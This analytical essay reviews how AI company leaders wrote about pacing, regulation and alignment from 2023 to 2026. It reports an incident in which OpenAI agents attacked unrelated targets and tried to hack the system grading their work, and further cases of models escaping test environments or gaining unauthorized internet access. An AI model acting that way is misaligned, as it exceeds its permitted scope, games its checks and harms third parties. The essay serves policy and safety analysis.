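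In June, Amodei's "Policy on the AI Exponential" gave a reason for this restraint. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, AI companies could see that their models might one day help somebody build biological weapons or misbehave on their own, but they did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency first, so that companies' disclosures would supply the evidence for stricter laws later. The company had already given Wiener much the same explanation in 2024.

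By June he thought the evidence had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cybersecurity abilities, he wrote, could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure. He now wanted rules like those for aircraft. Under Anthropic's proposal, an outside tester would have to examine every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the release. The tester could be a federal agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects.

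This is close to the licensing agency that Altman described to senators in 2023, and much stricter than what Anthropic had been willing to accept in California. Amodei wanted officials to use the power only against the four dangers, and he wanted the law to include protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. He thought even stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, but he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves".

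Anthropic filed draft paperwork for its stock market listing in early June, and in the week of the essay it released Claude Fable 5, the first public model in the same class as Mythos, as The Decoder reported. Selling such a model is compatible with warning about it if the safeguards work, but Amodei wanted an outsider to check whether they do.

### What the government did in June

Trump had already issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order did not require a license, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Amodei thanked the administration for the order in his June essay and asked for more, so the essay can't have caused it.

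On June 12, a day or two after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could restore them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In Lawfare's analysis, the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

Officials seem to have responded to the models more than to the companies' arguments. Altman had asked for licensing in 2023, and Anthropic had asked for government testing in March 2025. By the end of 2025, the most they had obtained was a federal center that tested models in cooperation with their developers. The administration began to hold up releases only after seeing what Mythos could do. It also used export law, which Amodei had not suggested for this purpose, against his own company. If officials had been following his proposal,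 they would have relied on outside test results and accepted its limits on their discretion. As far as outsiders can tell, the government got the power to block releases, as he had proposed, but without those protections.

It's hard to separate the two influences completely. Anthropic was a main source of information about Mythos, and officials may be more willing to believe that a company has built something dangerous if it has predicted this for years. Internal records might settle the question, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported.

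### The September essay

Three months after declining to get ahead of himself, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His January sentence about the power humanity was about to receive didn't mention the people responsible. This one does, since the same "we" who improve the models must slow down.

The first of Amodei's two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly building the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

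The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In Amodei's account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The swarm did little economic damage, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged that milder ones had happened at Anthropic.

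These reasons are unusually specific for a company's warning. Anyone can check in September 2027 whether agents can do what Amodei feared, whereas most warnings from 2023 gave no dates and were about systems that did not exist.

He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders enough time to confirm it. Companies would go on training. His plan had three steps:

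1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
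3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

With this plan, Amodei gave up part of the inevitability narrative. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had argued that somebody would build AGI anyway, and had hardly discussed how much sooner it would arrive because of their work. Amodei still thought somebody would build it, but he now argued that companies and governments could affect when it arrived, and that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

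The race with China makes that extra year or two hard to get. If Chinese developers are six months behind and do not slow down, American companies that delay by a year will lose their lead. Amodei therefore needs an agreement with China, a bigger lead, or both. He relies on export controls to widen the lead. In a paper describing two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. But the controls may also make China less willing to accept any agreement. Mowshowitz, who supports the controls, objected in January that Amodei's framing was aggressively adversarial.

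Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown earlier. He wrote that the idea "made little sense" in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for its six-month pause, because nobody could say what they would do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

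That answer is good for alignment research but poor for the rest of his plan. Nobody needs a powerful model to train evaluators, write auditing standards, change competition law or start talks with China, and all of these take years. In June, Amodei had compared governments to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Governments that slow would have benefited from a head start in 2023, but six months would have helped only a little, and they might have wasted it without an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

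### Who agreed and who objected

Altman replied on X within hours. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would bring in independent evaluators with the same kind of access, according to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*. Musk posted "Dario is right". In *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026), Gibson reported that Musk also repeated his view that AGI is more dangerous to humanity than nuclear weapons, and that Altman told his employees OpenAI was considering slowing development. Hassabis and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella agreed too, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

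Altman's reply means more than Musk's because he promised something outsiders can check. Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023 and started xAI the same year.

The main opponent in the industry was Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that a faster race requires. He had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay came out. Trump was much harsher. He had already rejected pacing on the grounds that it would give China an advantage, and on September 14 he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, *Hey Dario* (2026), a conservative editorial in the Washington Free Beacon, suggested that Amodei must be the most annoying chief executive in the country. Grech noted that by September 17 neither Altman nor Musk had defended pacing against the president.

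The companies had helped to spread Trump's objection. In their March 2025 submissions, OpenAI and Anthropic both put American leadership first. Officials who believed them had good reason to be suspicious when the same companies proposed eighteen months later to slow down.

### The Accord beside the essay

On September 29, seventeen days after the essay, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives, who signed for their companies, were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai and Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's provisions, which can be compared with what Amodei had asked for.

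| Amodei's proposal of September 12 | The Accord of September 29 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with ongoing access like an employee's | An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the company's controls work | Partial: no employee-like access |
| Evaluators examine training as well as finished models | The company monitors capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and the auditor checks those controls | Fairly close |
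| Evaluators report incidents | The auditor and the company's own teams report to a committee of its board | Partial |
| Governments require other frontier companies to take in evaluators | Voluntary, though laws may make sense eventually | None |
| Common safety standards for companies in democracies | Regular meetings to establish standards and best practices | Fairly close, for American companies |
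| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | No provision | None |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | No provision | None |

The Accord also has provisions that were not among Amodei's three steps. Under it, each company should have an internal team that checks whether the controls work, overseen by a committee of independent directors. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which their models reached systems outside their test environments, and those incidents are enough to explain the hacking provision, whether or not Amodei's essay influenced it.

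The Accord's structure may not come from the essay either. Listed companies already oversee their accounts with internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and anyone with experience of corporate law could have suggested the same for AI. The companies' quick agreement to outside evaluators is better evidence of Amodei's influence, because Altman had publicly promised them in response to the essay.

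Amodei later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the Accord had "advocated similar steps across the industry". This is fair if he meant only the evaluators, but his central demand was to slow down. Basu summed up the Accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, treated the matter as settled and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

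According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. He also continued to oppose federal legislation. Amodei told reporters that everyone needed to work together to win the race and "win safely". He had returned to the White House's preferred language, though he could say he had never stopped wanting democracies to lead.

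Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" on the day of the Accord. OpenAI's founders had used the word in 2023 when they proposed an international inspection agency, but Trump did not take up that proposal. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI.

The administration gave the Accord no timetable at first. The White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and agreed on deadlines with the six companies on December 3. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards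 in place by January 31, 2027.

The last commitment is softer, since each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also noted that none of the deadlines requires an auditor to finish anything. A company could meet them all without learning whether its controls work.

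Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of this kind, saw a "giant loophole" in the Accord. The headline on Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. She has an obvious interest in the answer, but it is a good question. Accountants who audit a listed company need a license, follow public standards and can be punished for a bad audit, and the Accord creates nothing similar for AI.

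### Talks with China, and calls from Paris and Manchester

Diplomacy did produce something like Amodei's third step. Axios reported that after Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei applauded the White House for the channel in a footnote to his November essay. His essay is very unlikely to have led to it, since governments usually prepare state visits for months.

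Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America. Nothing they reportedly agreed to would slow AI research, but the talks weaken the claim that China would never discuss limits. The strongest version of the race narrative depends on that claim.

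On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year.

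On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it presides over the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and improve itself without human direction. This warning is almost the same as Amodei's first reason for slowing down. Amodei's November essay came out the same day, so it cannot have been the source, but Burnham could have drawn on Amodei's September essay, his own advisers, or researchers who had discussed the danger for years. Like Sunak in 2023, Burnham put international principles ahead of a British law.

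The signatories in Paris, and Burnham in his proposal, took up the parts of Amodei's plan that let outsiders see what companies are doing. These are also the oldest parts, since OpenAI had called for independent audits in February 2023. By early December, no government had sponsored Amodei's newest idea, an agreed limit on the speed of progress.

### Part 2, and what the companies did

Amodei published Part 2 four weeks after the midterm elections, when Democrats were preparing to take over both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, pointed out that the Democrats might pass a law even if the White House disliked it. Amodei proposed that such a law make companies assess the risks of their models, have the models tested and audited, and host embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve AI, to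 keep self-improvement from becoming fully recursive, and pace frontier development more generally. In September he had left the second step for companies to work out with government support, but now he wanted it in legislation.

Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believed developers could build it safely, though Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason concerns feasibility, and it applies to a long slowdown as well as to a pause. The difference in feasibility between the two must therefore lie in what governments and companies would accept, as with OpenAI's proposed speed limit of 2023. Amodei's view of what they would accept had changed a lot since January.

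Anthropic adopted some limits without waiting for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that it was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

If a company finishes a new frontier model every 91 days, a 14-day wait would leave it without the newest model's help about 15 percent of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would do so 66 to 99 percent of the time. Research would slow by less than this because older models could still help in the meantime. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days might still come close to interrupting the cycle that worries Amodei, while Anthropic's own 14-day wait only weakens it slightly. He presumably asks more of the law than of his own company because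 a company waiting alone for 90 days would fall behind its rivals.

Anthropic had gone public by then, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. One morning's price movement proves little, but it doesn't suggest that the announcement was costly.

Amodei says the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators. He had named METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, as an example of a suitable organization.

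OpenAI paused more of its work than Anthropic did, and for more immediate reasons. Axios reported that on August 18, almost four weeks before Amodei's essay, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. In early September, it delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. From September 20 to October 1, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

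When OpenAI resumed, it cut frontier training off from the live internet. It also built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Each of these steps responded to a specific failure or model, and two of them came before "We Must Pace the Frontier" was published. But they show that a leading company can stop its most important work for eleven days, which its 2025 statements about the race did not suggest.

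There is less evidence of a slowdown in the models themselves. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it the same month. Both companies had presumably started work on these models before September, so the delay Anthropic announced in November is a better test. Its effects will show only in 2027.

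### Should the industry set its own pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made the most thorough objection to the September essay, though he agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and accepted that Amodei believes what he writes. He denied that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from. He objected that Amodei wanted the public to trust the industry to regulate itself on terms that suited Anthropic, which already carried out the kinds of tests and audits that Amodei wanted the government to impose on everyone. He also objected that Amodei was worried enough to ask for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

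Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that the government requires banks to have those supervisors, and that banks listen to them because it can impose severe fines. He then asked who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic, which advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If they earned as much as the staff around them, he argued, the money would come from people with a stake in the company. If they earned a fifth of that, or $80,000 at the entry level, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He thought the result would probably resemble the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

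Karpf also quoted the blogger SE Gyges, who argued that METR has too few staff and too little independence to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Karpf preferred the approach of Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who wants the agency to hold AI companies liable for harm under existing laws. Courts may soon test a version of this approach. According to Duball, a class action accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer crime law in the Hugging Face incident.

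The essays contain two replies, and the simpler one is that Amodei did ask for government enforcement. In June he wanted officials to have the power to block a release, and in September he called on governments to require other companies to take in evaluators. In November, as Stanton reported, he warned that the public should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. Karpf's charge of self-regulation therefore fits the Accord, which he wrote before anyone had signed, better than it fits Amodei. But Amodei's requests don't answer the charge that Anthropic is choosing the rules, because a binding law can still follow one company's existing practices.

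The other reply is what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He wrote in November that a company that adopts a good practice attracts employees, customers and favorable coverage, and its rivals then copy the practice to compete. He described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which practice had made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits had done so, he wrote, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Altman's promise to take in evaluators, hours after Anthropic's, is a good example.

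However, the mechanism should work best for practices that cost little. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can easily afford a few evaluators, but a long wait before using its best model is expensive, and a rival gains by not waiting. There is also evidence that safety staff can lose such arguments inside a company. OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a *New York Times* report that Basu described. Outside evaluators might have made those warnings harder to ignore if they had been free to publish them.

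Other companies have begun to accept part of Karpf's conclusion. Microsoft's policy paper *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft wrote that companies and countries are in a race with no rules and "no clear finish line." It still wants industry expertise to inform the tests from the start, but would leave governments in charge of the requirements.

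## What the visions assumed about alignment, 2023 to 2026

Amodei's case for slowing down depends on the belief that researchers could make powerful AI much safer with another year or two. A delay would achieve little if they could not, and would only postpone the benefits if AI were already safe. The other visions also depend on beliefs about alignment, since nobody can count on an AI system to cure diseases if it may not do what its developers intend, but those beliefs were not always stated.

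An author can leave alignment out, or openly set it aside by describing only a future in which it works. An author who addresses it can treat it as a step to complete on the way to superintelligence, or as a condition developers must meet before they continue. The two can sound much alike, and the best way to tell them apart is to look for what the author thinks should happen if alignment fails.

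The table shows the results of this test for nine texts. The two from 2023 are Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, which explained the company's strategy, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a research program. The later texts include Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter by Zuckerberg, and *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), an essay by Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI.

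| Date | Text | Alignment is | Words that carry the assumption | If alignment fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic) | A condition | "We do not know how to train systems to robustly behave well" | Sound the alarm and try to prevent or halt development |
| July 2023 | *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI) | A step | "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" | Hope that the findings help people "plan appropriately" |
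| September 2024 | "The Intelligence Age" (Altman) | Left out | "we will solve the remaining problems" | Nothing |
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei) | Set aside | "if everything goes right" | "we're back to talking about risks" |
| June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman) | A step | "Solve the alignment problem" | Nothing |
| July 2025 | *Personal Superintelligence* (Meta) | Left out | "novel safety concerns" | Nothing |
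| November 2025 | *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman) | Partly a condition | "until we have that answer" | Consider other routes, including away from superintelligence |
| September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei) | A condition for speed | "adequate time to align and safeguard their models" | Slow down so that safety work can catch up |
| November 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei) | A condition | "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" | Anthropic stops |

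Both 2023 texts are about safety research, while the essays of 2024 and mid-2025 are about the benefits of AI. People write differently about these two subjects, so the companies did not necessarily care less about alignment in 2024 than in 2023. But many more people read the essays than the 2023 texts.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic compared the difficulty to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. People supervising an AI system much more competent than themselves would be in the novice's position, and if its goals conflicted with theirs, the consequences "could be dire".

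Anthropic did not know how hard this problem would turn out to be, so it described three scenarios and its role in each:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely sufficient. One of them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that rate highly. The main dangers left are misuse and disruption, and Anthropic's work would mostly bring the benefits sooner.
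- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and pass them on to others.
- In the pessimistic scenario, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic would collect evidence of this and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the danger. If the problem was only nearly unsolvable, it might instead push for a halt while research continued.

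Anthropic's text answers the question of failure more fully than any of the others. However, it did not estimate how likely each scenario was or name a result that would show which one we are in. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and concluded that it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

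Taken literally, that rule is very strict for a company that builds frontier models. Anthropic kept building them because, as its founders had argued, researchers need such models to study their safety. So the research needed to tell the scenarios apart also produces the systems that would be dangerous in the worst one. To address this, Anthropic planned to commit publicly to going beyond certain levels of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and it released its Responsible Scaling Policy later that year.

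### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI was just as frank in July 2023. "Currently, we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI", it wrote, adding that its existing methods relied on human supervision and would not scale to systems much smarter than people. It set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to solve the core technical problems in four years, and promised the work 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027.

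The plan was to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align stronger systems. Getting the first such system right would take three kinds of work:

1. Train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate its answers.
2. Search automatically for bad behavior, and for signs of trouble inside the model.
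3. Deliberately train some misaligned models and check that the tests catch them.

Checking the tests on deliberately misaligned models is a good idea, because otherwise a clean result could mean either a safe model or a weak test. But it can only show that the tests catch the kinds of misalignment that researchers thought to create.

In a footnote, OpenAI said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety communities that it had solved it. Outsiders could have held OpenAI to this demanding standard. OpenAI's only statement about failure was "we hope our findings let us and the community plan appropriately". It did not say that it would refrain from building superintelligence in 2027 if the team had failed, so the table counts alignment here as a step.

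The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it had never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

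The promise had been vague from the start. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The 20 percent was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not computing power it would buy later. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, that 20 percent would come to 2 percent of the new total.

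The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. After Leike's complaint, Altman and Brockman thanked him and wrote that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That may well be a good way to decide whether a model is fit for release, but deciding that is a different goal from learning by 2027 how to control a superintelligence.

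### Essays that start from success

Altman published "The Intelligence Age" four months after the team broke up. Windows Central's *Sam Altman claims superintelligence might only be a few thousand days away* quotes him as writing that many details remained to be worked out but "it's a mistake to get distracted by any particular challenge". He added, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." Those problems presumably include alignment. Axios noted that he did not try to answer experts who feared that a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators.

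The success of deep learning is a poor reason for confidence about alignment. OpenAI had argued in 2023 that alignment would get harder as models improved, because people would lose the ability to check the models' work. Altman's evidence that models would keep improving was therefore also evidence that this problem was getting closer.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is more open about assuming that AI will be aligned. He wrote that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and added in parentheses that "if we have an unaligned AI, we're back to talking about risks". That assumption is reasonable in an essay about what AI could achieve, as long as someone discusses the risk of misalignment before people decide whether to accept it.

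But Amodei's forecasts depend on alignment in a second, less obvious way. He expects human rules, such as those for clinical trials, to be one of the limits on how fast AI could change the world, and he counts on AI to respect them because it is aligned. If AI were not aligned, readers could no longer rely on the benefits he describes or the moderate pace he expects.

By June 2025 Altman had brought alignment back into his account of the future. He suggested in *The Gentle Singularity* that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem and "Then focus on making superintelligence cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated". He defined a solution as a robust guarantee, which is at least as demanding as OpenAI's 2023 standard. But he also wrote in the essay that the takeoff had already started. If it continues whether or not anyone has that guarantee, solving alignment has a deadline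 that nobody controls, and he did not say what to do if alignment isn't solved in time.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". In July 2026, just after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Altman said that for the first time in more than a decade he had thought about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). The remark may reflect his curiosity more than his plans, but nobody had completed his first step.

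In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg mentioned "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would need to be rigorous about mitigating them, but he did not name alignment. He also promised everyone a superintelligence that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". That is close to a definition of an aligned system, so he was assuming that someone had solved alignment.

In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg published a 14-page letter that proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. He argued that if everyone has a powerful AI, no government or company can gather too much power. This is a reasonable answer to the danger of a dictator using obedient AI, but it does much less about AI that disobeys people, because distributing AI balances power among them only if each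 system serves its owner. A billion copies of one model would also share its flaws.

The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* reported that Zuckerberg had suggested Meta might share "intermediate training checkpoints", or partly trained versions of its models, with governments. Inspectors could then look for problems before a model was finished.

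### Suleyman's narrower superintelligence

Suleyman distinguished containment, which means securing and controlling a system, from alignment, which means making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. He thought that a superintelligence able to improve itself would need both "constantly, in perpetuity", and that every laboratory, startup and government would have to keep up the effort. He wrote that nobody he had encountered "has a reassuring answer" about how to guarantee its safety, and invited anyone who found this too dramatic to send him a rebuttal.

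He proposed to avoid part of the problem by building what he called humanist superintelligence, meaning systems that far exceed people in particular fields, such as medicine, but have limited autonomy. He expected these to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability because accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

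The basic idea is sound, since a system that can only read X-rays has few ways to escape human control. But Suleyman's examples are not all narrow. The first is a companion for everyone that helps them learn, work and feel supported, which covers most of life. Another, Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, solved 85 percent of a set of very hard published medical cases, against about 20 percent for doctors. It did so by coordinating general-purpose language models, so the narrow product still depended on broad models.

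Suleyman also kept his position flexible. He wrote that "until we have that answer", people need to understand all the avenues, including those that lead away from superintelligence, which means developers should consider alternatives but need not wait. He acknowledged that less safe versions might be able to develop faster, and called this a collective action problem for companies and governments to solve together. Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* reported doubts about whether such pledges could survive competition from rivals with fewer public commitments.

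### What would make Anthropic stop

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that he believed "deeply in our ability to prevail" over the dangers of AI, and he called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. By September he thought that prevailing would take more time than the industry was allowing itself. In the November essay he explained that both positions came from his belief that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and he thought that people could make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

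Amodei then made the plainest promise in any of these texts, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This still differs from the company's position in 2023, when it said it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had evidence against that. In November 2026, Amodei started from the belief that safe AI is possible and promised to stop if he changed his mind. A company could hold both views, but the burden of proof now falls on the pessimistic one, and Amodei did not say what evidence would change his mind.

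The promise also covers only Anthropic. In 2023 the company said that in the worst case it would try to get the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous AI. Amodei now describes a general pause as infeasible. If alignment turned out to be impossible and he was right about a pause, Anthropic would stop while its competitors carried on.

### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 points to humanity if it is aligned and −100 if it is not. Suppose also that each year of delay takes 2 points off the good outcome, because people die of diseases that AI would have cured. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

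| Invented case | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is certain to succeed | 100 | 98 |
| 90% chance of success, and waiting does not change it | 80 | 78.2 |
| 90% chance now, 93% after a year of research | 80 | 84.1 |
| As above, but with a 10% chance that a rival with a 70% chance of success builds it first | 80 | 79.6 |

Building now, when the chance is 90 percent, has a value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. Waiting until the chance is 93 percent has a value of 0.93 × 98 − 0.07 × 100, or about 84.1.

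If alignment is certain, waiting has only downsides, so an author who leaves alignment out will naturally think that building AI faster helps people. Lowering the chance of alignment to 90 percent makes the future much worse on average, but it favors a one-year delay only if someone learns something useful in that year. Someone who thinks alignment research is hopeless therefore has no reason to prefer the delay, though they have plenty of reason to prefer never building the AI.

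A little progress during the year is enough to make waiting the better choice. The chance of success has to rise only from 90 to about 90.9 percent to make up for the lost benefits, because failure is so much worse than a year's delay. If the delay lost 10 points of benefit instead of 2, the chance would have to rise to about 94.7 percent.

The last row adds the risk that somebody less careful takes the lead. Even a modest risk of this is enough to cancel the gain from a year of research. This is why Amodei wants other companies to slow down too, and wants export controls to lengthen the American lead. The dispute over pacing therefore depends on two quantities that nobody has measured well: how much safer a year of work would make AI, and how likely a rival is to use that year to get ahead.

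### The engineering defense

The companies have a serious reply to the charge that they are assuming success. They argue that alignment is an engineering problem and that engineers make progress by building and testing things. In 2023 OpenAI called alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and hoped to recruit experts who had never worked on it. Anthropic thought that researchers without real systems to study could easily spend years on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Amodei made the same argument in September 2026 when he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

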